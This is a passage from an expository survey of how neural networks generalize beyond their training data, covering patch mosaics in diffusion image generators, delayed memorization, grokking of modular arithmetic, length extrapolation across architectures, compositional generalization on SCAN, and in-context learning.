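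A training set of two two-pixel images, one all black (−1, −1) and one all white (1, 1), shows how locality allows new images. The ideal denoiser returns tanh((y₁ + y₂)/σ²) for both pixels, so they always end up the same colour. A denoiser with a one-pixel window returns tanh(y₁/σ²) for the first pixel and tanh(y₂/σ²) for the second. Starting from (1, −0.5), it produces (1, −1), one white pixel and one black. It can produce four images, two of which are not in the training set. At 32 × 32 pixels, all-black and all-white training images would give 2^1024 possible images, or about 10^308.

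Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that satisfies both constraints. Let p stand for a patch, a window-sized piece cut from any training image at any position, and let c(p) be the value of its central pixel. The denoised value of pixel x is

D(x) = Σₚ wₚ(x)·c(p), where wₚ(x) is proportional to exp(−‖y(x) − p‖²/2σ²)

Here y(x) is the noisy window around x, and the weights again sum to 1. The formula is the ideal denoiser with patches in place of whole images, and each pixel has its own set of weights. Kamb and Ganguli call the image generator that uses this formula the equivariant local score machine. It needs no training, but with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has to compare the window around each pixel with about 51 million patches at every step.

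A denoiser with equivariance but no locality can generate only shifted copies of the training images. One with locality but no equivariance can combine patches from different images, but each patch has to stay in its original position. A denoiser with both can combine patches from different images and place them in any position.

The generated image is a mosaic of overlapping training patches, and each patch must be consistent with its neighbours. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if generation settles on a final image, every pixel in it equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to its own window. In their example, the training images are all black or all white and the windows are 3 × 3 pixels, so each pixel must have the majority colour of its window. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, because six of the nine pixels in each window have the central pixel's colour. A single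 black pixel on a white background does not, because the other eight pixels in its window are white.

### Predicting individual pictures

The formula makes a demanding prediction, because it gives a particular picture for each sample of starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a small residual network with eight layers and a U-Net. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 samples of noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. The measure was r², which is 1 for a perfect match. They also compared the networks' pictures with those of the ideal denoiser, which are always copies of training images. The medians were:

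| Training images | Residual network: formula | Residual network: copies | U-Net: formula | U-Net: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The match is impressive, though the columns for copies show that an r² well above zero is easy to get on simple images. The comparison is most informative for CIFAR-10, where the formula does far better than copies. The networks in the table removed the noise in 150 steps. The match was worse with 20 steps, and Kamb and Ganguli don't know why.

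The theory also takes its window sizes from the trained networks. Kamb and Ganguli measured which size best matched each network at each noise level and put those sizes into the formula. In both networks, the effective window was large at the start of generation and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end. They cannot yet predict these sizes. But a few window sizes could hardly encode the details of 100 different pictures, so the agreement is strong evidence for the rest of the formula.

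The small windows explain why image generators often draw hands with too many fingers, and why the networks trained on clothing drew trousers with three legs. Late in generation the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so the formula fills in one side of the picture without any information about how many legs are on the other. When given the same starting noise as the networks, the formula also produced three-legged trousers.

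Distant parts of a picture can still influence each other over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, used locality and equivariance to predict that early in generation this influence spreads like Brownian motion, so reaching twice as far takes four times as long in a suitable measure of time. Their experiments on grids of −1s and +1s and on MNIST agreed with the prediction.

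### Where the formula fits less well

Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros, which breaks equivariance near the edges. Zeros in a window indicate roughly where it is, so Kamb and Ganguli compared such a window only with training patches at the same distance from the edge. When they removed this information by training a residual network on MNIST with opposite edges joined together, its pictures looked more like textures than digits, and the match fell to 0.77.

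Faces were an exception for the U-Net. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA photograph, and a version of the formula that kept every patch in its original position matched the U-Net better, at 0.90 against 0.85. The U-Net's layers combine information from the whole image, so its output can depend on a pixel's position even far from the edge. The residual network's windows are at most 17 pixels wide, so it has no position information far from the edge, and its faces were less well structured.

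Many image generators also use self-attention, which lets any part of an image directly affect any other. The theory does not explain what attention adds, but Kamb and Ganguli tested its formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. The formula predicted the network's images with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copies of training images. In many cases the network seemed to have turned part of the formula's mosaic into a recognizable object and smoothed the background. In others the network's picture was coherent but looked little like the formula's.

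Purely local denoisers may also be unable to handle one stage of generation. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* divides generation into an early and a late phase, separated by a narrow transition where local denoisers necessarily fail. The paper locates this transition in experiments on MNIST and suggests using a global network only there, with small local networks the rest of the time.

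### Does locality come from the network or the pictures?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) agree that trained denoisers rely on small windows, but in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* they present evidence that the windows come from the image data.

A linear denoiser for two pixels suggests that a denoiser with no built-in window would still learn to ignore distant pixels. Suppose the pixels and the noise all have variance 1. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.9, as neighbours in a photograph might, the best estimate of the first pixel gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. If they are uncorrelated, as distant pixels might be, the weight on the other pixel is zero. The learned window also shrinks as the noise falls. With a noise variance of 0.01, the weight on the correlated neighbour is only 0.04.

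Kamb and Ganguli's results are consistent with this explanation. Small windows described the U-Net well even though, unlike the residual network, it has no built-in limit on its window size. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also reproduces trained networks' pictures by combining local denoisers. It notes that diffusion models built in different ways tend to produce similar images if they have the same training data, which is further evidence for an explanation based on the data.

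Levine and Weiss tested both explanations by changing the network while keeping the data fixed. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started each from the same noise. A U-Net shrinks the image several times and then enlarges it, and each extra shrinking step widens the window.

| Change to the U-Net | Pictures |
|---|---|
| None (shrinks three times) | new, fairly realistic faces |
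| Shrinks four times | mostly copies of training images |
| Shrinks twice | highly distorted |
| Fewer channels | blurred |
| Opposite edges joined | features out of place |

The data can't be the whole explanation, because every version was trained on the same data. Window size can't be the whole explanation either, because the last two versions had the same windows as the standard one. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the inductive bias of its architecture suits the images. The experiment is small, and they show sample pictures without counting how many are copies. But it is hard to see how correlations between pixels alone could explain why one U-Net copied faces while another generated new ones.

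Even a fully connected network, which has no windows, can generate new images. With 1,000 units in its hidden layers, such a network reproduced the 1,000 training faces, but with 500 or 100 units it generated new, less detailed faces. Locality is thus one of several constraints that prevent copying, and it also suits photographs.

### Two networks, no shared photographs

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether a network's output depends on the particular images it was trained on. They divided CelebA into two sets with no photographs in common, trained a U-Net on each, and had both networks generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their own training images. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of their training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that didn't closely resemble any of the training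 photographs.

This is better evidence of generalization than a low test error. If the second network produces almost the same face without training on any of the first one's photographs, no particular photograph can be the source. However, a few starting samples led to clearly different faces. The experiment also doesn't show that the shared result is correct, since two networks with the same architecture could make the same mistakes.

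To find out what the architecture contributes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how small changes to a noisy image affect the denoiser's output. Around any one image, the denoiser behaves as if it splits the image into a set of patterns, keeps the strong ones and shrinks the weak ones, which are mostly noise. The patterns, which the researchers call geometry-adaptive harmonic bases, were waves that followed the outlines of objects and filled the smooth areas between them.

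Such patterns are known to be nearly ideal for images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, and the networks performed almost as well as possible on artificial images of this kind. But the patterns also appeared where they hurt performance. One training set contained only pictures of a disk whose position, size and two shades of grey varied. Five patterns are enough to describe any small change to such a picture, but the network also kept some of the waves, and therefore some of the noise.

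In the most direct test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of all 100,000 faces in the same random way. This lost no information, since a perfect denoiser could unscramble the pixels, remove the noise and scramble them again. But the network did much worse than on ordinary faces. Its inductive bias evidently suits pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related.

The waves may be specific to convolution. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for them in convolutional U-Nets, but the transformer it studied doesn't appear to be biased towards them. The new pictures from transformer-based generators must then come from some other bias, or from something besides architecture.

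### Stopping before the copies appear

Training time is another possible reason. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces and checked the generated pictures throughout training. They counted a picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of 4 million weights, picture quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, the pictures are therefore both good and new from about 100,000 to 300,000 steps. With 10,000 images, this period extends to about 3 million steps.

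Bonnaire and colleagues used every image at every training step, so each image came up as often in a large training set as in a small one. Larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size, so the delay can't be due only to each image coming up less often.

Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions first and sharp jumps much later. The copying solution for the one-pixel denoiser is hard to learn because it contains such a jump. At σ = 0.1, tanh(y/σ²) rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as y goes from −0.02 to 0.02. Bonnaire and colleagues also proved that two separate timescales arise in a simplified network that trains only its output layer.

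In Bonnaire and colleagues' account, architecture alone prevents copying only when the training set is too large for the network to store. With smaller sets, they think networks avoid copying mainly because training stops before it begins. Larger networks produced good images sooner but also started copying sooner.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tested this account more broadly by training U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of images, network sizes, batch sizes and learning rates. Again, the time before copying grew in proportion to the number of training images. Larger networks copied sooner, but their best pictures before that point were also better, so a simple ratio of network size to data can't explain the results. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best pictures.

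A common measure of quality compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Unexpectedly, it gave almost the same score against training images as against test images, even after the network had begun to copy its training images, because the two sets of real images have similar statistics. A good score therefore doesn't show that a generator's pictures are new. Another surprise was that quality on CIFAR-10 got worse for a while during training and then improved again, which nobody has explained.

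Marion and Wu conclude that researchers largely know why large diffusion models don't copy their training images: training on a large dataset ends long before copying would begin. They think the more pressing question is what the networks learn before then. They left architecture out because different architectures are hard to compare fairly, so their results don't count against Kamb and Ganguli.

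The two kinds of explanation fit together fairly well. Training time explains why a U-Net capable of copying usually doesn't, but not why its pictures are good, since Levine and Weiss's distorted faces weren't copies either. Good pictures require the network's bias to suit the images, as the scrambled faces show. In Kamb and Ganguli's residual network, the built-in window prevents the network from learning the ideal denoiser for the whole image, however long training lasts.

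### Is a mosaic interpolation?

At every step, Kamb and Ganguli's formula sets each pixel to a weighted average of training pixels, with weights that depend on similarity. This is example-weighted prediction, more literally than in almost any other network. The ideal denoiser also computes a weighted average of training examples, but it only copies them. The local formula produces new images because it compares windows instead of whole images, and in the residual network the architecture limits the size of those windows.

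The finished picture usually lies outside the convex hull of the training images, so it is not interpolation in that sense. For example, the hull of the two-pixel images (−1, −1) and (1, 1) is the line segment between them, which contains only pairs of equal greys. The new image (1, −1) is off that segment, but each of its pixels is an exact copy of a training pixel, so the network extrapolates by combining familiar pieces in a new way.

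Exact fitting does not explain the mosaic of patches either, because the best possible fit would produce copies of the training pictures. The mosaic is better described as success near the training data, if nearness is measured between patches. A generated sleeve looks right because its patches resemble patches of real sleeves, and so do the patches of a shirt with three sleeves. Small convolutional generators therefore do recombine their training data, as critics say. But critics would be wrong to infer that the generated pictures lie between the training pictures, or that the data alone determine how the patches combine.

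## Can a network learn a rule from only part of its cases?

Learning a rule such as "copy the input" or "add the two numbers" is harder than recombining familiar patches, as small convolutional image generators do, because the rule also holds for cases that resemble no training example. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks to copy strings of ten binary digits. The networks learned the task when trained on all 1,024 strings, but when trained on only the 512 even numbers, which end in 0, they failed on the odd ones. Given ten 1s, for example, a network returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

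Every training output ended in 0, so Marcus grants that the network's answer is a reasonable guess. But when he asked people informally, they copied the odd numbers too.

### The digit that was always zero

Two digits are enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose a network has inputs p and q and computes

first output = a·p + b·q

second output = c·p + d·q

All four weights start at 0.1, and the training examples are 00 → 00 and 10 → 10. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. Training moves a to 1 and c to 0, but b and d, which multiply q, stay at 0.1 because q is 0 in both examples. For the input 11, the network returns 1.1 and 0.1. These round to 1 and 0, so the second digit is wrong.

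Hidden layers don't solve the problem. The weights into the last output unit change only in response to that unit's own error, not the errors that teach the other output units to copy. The last unit's correct output was always 0 in training, so it learns to return 0.

If both positions instead share one weight, the outputs are w·p and w·q. Training on the example 10 → 10 brings w to 1, so the network copies 11 correctly. Only the architecture has changed, not the training data.

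*Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) compared two kinds of layer on copying five-digit binary numbers. After training only on even numbers, a layer with separate weights for each position had an error of 0.99 on odd numbers, while a convolutional layer had an error of 0.00003. The convolution's filter covered five digits, so the layer still had to learn to copy the middle digit and ignore the other four. The same filter could have learned to shift every digit by one place, which doubles the number. The architecture therefore made the layer apply the same rule at every position, but the layer had to learn which rule from the even numbers.

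The layer with separate weights also succeeded when Mitchell and colleagues wrote every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The last input was then always 1 during training, so gradient descent could adjust its weight. They call this "a cheap hack" because it stops working if more than one digit stays constant.

They found a similar effect in language. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A network trained to recognize contradictions recognized 86% of those in the test data, but only 78% when the order of the two sentences was reversed. A version that applied the same weights to both orders and added the results scored 86% on the original order and 85% on the reversed one.

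Critics of early drafts had suggested a shared weight to Marcus, in which a window moves along the string and copies one digit at a time. Marcus agreed that this works, but called it an implementation of a symbolic rule, "copy each digit in turn". That is a fair defence of his main thesis, which was about whether the mind uses such rules. But by agreeing that the window works, he also conceded that the right architecture can let a network generalize beyond its training examples.

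The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised a different objection to Marcus's claims. He said that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes old and new cases look the same. This describes the shared weight well, since it had already copied a 1 in the first position. But that representation came from the decision to share the weight, not from the training data.

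Copying is also a limited test. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that copying has no single meaning when inputs and outputs are of different kinds, such as the pixels of a digit and the digit's name.

Marcus counts a new input as inside the "training space" if each of its features had the same value in at least one training example. The odd numbers are outside, because the last digit was never 1 in training. This test is easier to pass than the convex hull test. In the three-bit problem from the first section, for example, the missing cases with u = 1 and v = 1 are inside the training space but outside the hull.

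### Filling in an addition table

Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, an example of addition modulo 12. The addition table for a modulus P has P² entries, and researchers train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. Every number appears in both positions during training, so the test entries are inside Marcus's training space. The network has to extrapolate to new pairs of numbers, but not to numbers outside the range it has seen.

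In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training data in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. They called this delayed success grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was only just large enough for the network to learn the rule. In a related task on rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the training time by 40% to 50%.

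The network never learned some rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed on the hidden entries even after training on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network computes after it has succeeded. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, and it added angles with two standard identities:

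cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The identities give

cos(A + B) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer c as cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock. The method needs no separate step for going past 12, because 420° and 60° point in the same direction.

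With all 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network instead used five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart rather than one. If the five scores count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5 and the next number gets about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all other frequencies.

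The mechanism also explains how 30% of the table can be enough. The network has to learn angles for only 113 numbers, and each number appears in dozens of training examples. With the right angles, the identities give all 12,769 entries.

### Why similar cases give the wrong answer

Predicting a hidden entry from the most similar examples fails badly on this task. Suppose a learner has the whole clock table except 9 + 5. The 22 most similar entries share either the 9 or the 5. None of them has the correct answer, 2, because changing only one of the two numbers always changes the answer. Each of the 11 wrong answers appears twice. Among the 121 entries that share neither number, 2 appears 11 times and each wrong answer 10 times. A method that gives more weight to more similar examples therefore ranks the correct answer last.

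A kernel method can use the small surplus among the dissimilar entries by giving some examples negative weights, but this takes a lot of data. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that methods with a fixed kernel that treats all numbers alike need at least a constant fraction of the table, however large P is. They also proved that two-layer networks with suitably limited weights need a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/∛P, so making P eight times larger roughly halves the fraction.

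Once a network has computed the angle of the sum, it represents 9 + 5 the same way as 10 + 4 and 1 + 1. Averaging over similar cases would then give the right answer. The trained network can still be a weighted sum over training examples in Domingos's sense, but training first has to make the right cases similar.

This may also explain the delay, if the network first fits the training data in the lazy way and learns features later. In experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, the tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then it changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it.

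Nanda and colleagues found that the rule forms more gradually than the test accuracy suggests. Their network first memorized the training data, then built up the circular representation. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related explanation, in which weight decay favours the general solution because it is more efficient than memorizing. That explanation correctly predicted that networks can also "ungrok", or lose the general solution. However, weight decay can't be essential in every case, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example.

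A network may learn part of a rule even if it never succeeds at the task. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied ReLU networks trained with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. When the researchers built an idealized network using the angles they read from the weights, it reached 95.8%. This accuracy depended partly on the researchers knowing what form the idealized network should take, but random angles could not have produced it.

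A network can also learn the circular solution when it draws the answer as an image instead of choosing it from a list. The diffusion model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) did so, and it also showed grokking and combined periodic features using the same identities.

### The same rule without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking with a kernel method that has no layers and doesn't use gradient descent. Their method, the recursive feature machine, repeats three steps:

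1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel.
2. Measure which changes to the inputs affect the output most, averaged over the training examples.
3. Transform the inputs so that those changes count for more.

The tests covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training error was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for the first several rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.

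During those early rounds, neither the training error nor the test error improved, but the transformation of the inputs steadily became more regular. By the end, for addition and subtraction, the strength of the link between two numbers depended only on their sum or difference around the circle. Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights of neural networks.

Transforming the inputs with a random pattern of this kind was enough for an ordinary Gaussian kernel to solve the task without any feature learning. The transformation also helped neural networks. With 17.5% of the table as training data, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with the original inputs hadn't done so after 3,000.

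Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) had already observed grokking in other models, including linear regression, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. The delay is therefore not specific to neural networks. Mallinar and colleagues argue that a general explanation can't depend on weight decay, the size of the weights or a switch from lazy to rich training, and they credit feature learning instead.

This is evidence against crediting depth or activation functions with finding the rule. But the recursive feature machine has an inductive bias too, since a kernel machine without the second and third steps fails. The result also doesn't explain why learned features lead to the right completion of the table. Mallinar and colleagues say they know of no simple preference, such as one for smooth functions, that would select that completion.

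### Longer inputs than any in training

None of these experiments tests extrapolation in range, because a network that has learned the whole table for 113 still has no input for a 114th number. To test extrapolation in length, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* also trained networks to add between 2 and 19 numbers and tested them on up to 811. With enough training data, two-layer sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate. ReLU networks struggled even at the training lengths and fell to chance on much longer inputs.

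The networks received only a count of how often each number occurred. A sine unit can turn the counts into a total angle, which stays correct however many times it goes round the circle. A ReLU network without biases can't do this, because doubling every count doubles all its scores. It therefore has to give 3 + 1 and 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 the same answer, although the correct answers modulo 12 are 4 and 8. Neither the ReLU networks nor the sine networks in the comparison had biases, which put the ReLU networks at a disadvantage.

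Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran a much broader test, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500 symbols. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the kind of memory they need. The simplest tasks need only a fixed amount of memory. Others need a stack, from which a program can read only the last item it added, or a tape, on which it can move back and forth.

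A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, with the same weights at every step. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate update. Delétang and colleagues also gave some RNNs a stack or a tape. These are the average accuracies on the longer sequences for some of the tasks, taking the best run for each architecture:

| Task | Memory needed | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
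|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Reverse a string | stack | 62% | 61% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Repeat a string | tape | 50% | 58% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| Multiply binary numbers | tape | 50% | 53% | 53% | 59% | 52% |
| Sort symbols | tape | 28% | 99% | 78% | 71% | 92% |

Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other four tasks. In most cases, an RNN succeeded if it had the kind of memory the task needs. The exceptions were multiplication, which takes more steps than any of these networks could perform, and sorting, which is possible with counters that LSTMs can learn to use.

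More data would not have closed the gaps. Delétang and colleagues generated new training sequences throughout, yet some networks fitted the training lengths perfectly and never extended to longer ones. Because every network had the same data, this is some of the clearest evidence that architecture affects extrapolation. The researchers acknowledge, though, that a failure shows only that their training didn't find a solution, not that the architecture has none. The scores also come from the best of ten starting points, so they don't measure how reliably an architecture succeeds.

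### A small circuit that training misses

Parity is the clearest case of a solution that exists but is hard to find. To compute it, an RNN only needs to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The trained RNN had four clusters of internal states, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last digit. The transformer did little better than guessing, although David Chiang and Peter Cholak built one by hand in 2022 that computes parity correctly. Training also missed a solution that was known to exist in Courtois and colleagues' narrow parity networks.

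One difficulty for transformers is that attention computes averages. If it weights all digits equally, one extra 1 changes the average by 1/40 in a string of 40 digits, but by only 1/500 in a string of 500. Since every extra 1 flips the correct answer, the later layers have to respond to smaller differences as strings get longer.

Delétang and colleagues suspect that position encodings are another cause. Attention by itself ignores the order of the symbols, so engineers add a position encoding, a set of numbers that indicates where each symbol is. Longer inputs have positions that never occurred in training. In the transformer they examined, first-layer activations for strings of length 50 resembled those for length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different, so the later layers received values outside the range they had seen in training. The researchers tried five options, including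 no encoding, and none fixed the problem.

A transformer with causal attention, which reads from left to right, can learn positions without a position encoding, and leaving the encoding out can work better. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and co-authors compared several encodings in such transformers in 2023, and using none gave the best overall results on longer inputs.

Another approach is to share weights across layers. A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. On parity, each repetition can process one more digit, much as an RNN does. Ying Fan and co-authors reported in 2024 that looped transformers could do parity, addition and copying on inputs much longer than those in training. The researchers had to specify how many repetitions each training example needed, so they supplied part of the algorithm.

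### Which rules extend to longer inputs?

Success on longer inputs depends heavily on the task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that model size and the number of training examples often don't determine success. Hattie Zhou and co-authors proposed an explanation in 2024. As *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarizes it, a transformer can extend an algorithm to longer inputs if a sufficiently simple program for it exists in RASP, a programming language designed to match a transformer's operations. This is a conjecture about inductive bias, namely that among the many functions that agree on short inputs, training tends to find one that is simple for a transformer to compute.

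*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all strings. Comparing two simple machines makes this plausible. One always returns the parity. The other does the same until it has read a hundred 1s, and then always returns 0. They agree on all strings of up to 99 digits, but the second machine needs about a hundred internal states to count that far. Limiting the number of states therefore limits the length of the shortest string on which two such machines differ.

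The theorem guarantees success at every length if such a transformer can compute the true rule and the trained network is right on all the shorter strings. The second condition is very demanding, since there are about 10^30 binary strings of length 100. The paper, subtitled "a few long strings can beat many short ones", also derives bounds for limited samples.

In practice, large increases in length are still difficult to achieve reliably, even with carefully tuned position encodings, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The paper avoids this problem on Sudoku puzzles by having its transformer write out its reasoning in segments and summarize each one before starting the next. The segments stay about as long as those in training, while the total reasoning becomes orders of magnitude longer. The paper acknowledges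 that this is much easier than handling a longer input.

### New combinations of known words

Using language constantly requires extrapolating to new combinations. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people's abilities come in related groups, a property philosophers call systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives the example that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the design of neural networks guarantees systematicity.

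Marcus found a failure of this kind in a follow-up experiment. A network first learned to copy all strings and then learned to reverse even ones. It didn't reverse odd ones, although it had already learned to copy strings ending in 1.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a larger test, called SCAN, in 2018. A network receives a command such as "walk twice" and has to output the actions WALK WALK. When the researchers held out random commands for testing, recurrent networks got more than 99% of them right. In a harder version, the training data contained "jump" only on its own but contained other verbs in all kinds of combinations. The networks then got about 1% right on commands such as "jump twice". When "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, they got about 90% right, probably because commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left.

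Both words in "jump twice" appear in the training data, so the command is inside Marcus's training space if each word counts as a feature. But the same data are also consistent with a language in which "jump" never combines with other words, so a learner needs some reason to treat "jump" like the other verbs.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer can learn to combine words in new ways if its training requires it. They trained the network on a long series of small tasks in which the words had different meanings each time, so memorizing meanings didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples in its input and then combine them. On instructions made of invented words, the network and people both answered about 80% correctly. A transformer with similar training made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands in SCAN.

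This is strong evidence that a network can combine familiar words in new ways without a special architecture. But the researchers designed the tasks to reward exactly this skill, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training is enough. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* holds that networks do not represent the parts of a sentence as parts "by default", and that view is compatible with a network needing special training to do so.

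With the new training, Lake and Baroni's transformer still failed on a version of SCAN in which the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training.

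## Do language models go beyond their training text?

Researchers who train a small network know exactly which cases they left out, but they usually don't know this for a large language model, because it learns from trillions of tokens that its makers rarely publish. A model that answers a hard question correctly may have seen the same question in its training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard test questions often appear in training text, and that reworded copies can also affect scores, even though searches for matching phrases miss them. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle anything new.

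Researchers can get round this by training models on artificial data or by giving them unsolved problems. The two approaches have produced very different results.

### Learning a function from the prompt

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) studies it in a transformer trained on numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of a single function (x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), ...), and the function changed from one sequence to the next. The network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. It trained on about a billion sequences.

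In one experiment, half the training functions were weighted sums of 20 inputs, and the other half were weighted sums with only two nonzero weights. After 16 examples of a new function, the network predicted about as well as networks trained only on that function's family, which earlier work had found to be nearly optimal. A network trained on only one family did poorly on the other.

Unlike new photographs, most of these new functions probably lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. If we describe each function by its 20 weights, it takes very roughly 22,000 training functions to surround a typical new one, and the network was trained on hundreds of millions.

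Another network, trained on straight lines and cosine waves, could continue either from a few examples. Its predictions were erratic outside those families, when the examples came from a line and a wave added together in similar proportions. It also failed on waves with extreme frequencies, which made up only about 100 of the billion training sequences, but it could handle frequencies that were merely uncommon.

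Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on inductive biases. That describes their network well, but they varied only the data and the network's size, not its type, so the experiment could not show what another architecture would do. The training also rewarded the network for treating every function as either a line or a wave, and nothing in the data indicated that the two could be added.

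### When one number is much larger than the rest

In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture. They trained transformers on two tasks: deciding whether every number in a list is positive, and working out a function ax + b from examples. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so nearly all were between −3 and 3.

The networks did well on similar numbers but failed when a list contained a much larger one. For example, a network classified any list containing a 70 as all positive, whatever the other numbers were, though it could still classify each number correctly on its own. Networks with 1 to 18 layers had similar problems. So did networks made only of attention layers, which suggested that attention was the cause.

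Attention gives each token a score z, and a formula called softmax makes the token's weight proportional to e^z. If five tokens have scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last one gets 93% of the weight. If every score is ten times larger, it gets practically all. A large input produces large scores, so the other tokens have almost no effect on the output.

Naim and colleagues replaced e^z with a function that grows more slowly. For positive scores it is (1 + bz)^n, where b and n are learned in training. With b = n = 1, the last of the five tokens gets 43% of the weight, and 54% after the tenfold increase. Networks with this formula made fewer errors on larger numbers, longer lists and steeper functions. They still did poorly when both the inputs and the functions differed greatly from those in training.

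Since the data and the training procedure stayed the same, this is good evidence that architecture affects extrapolation in range. But a model can also handle large numbers without a new formula. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model from Meta that uses softmax, did so after fine-tuning on the task, although it couldn't handle lists longer than those in training.

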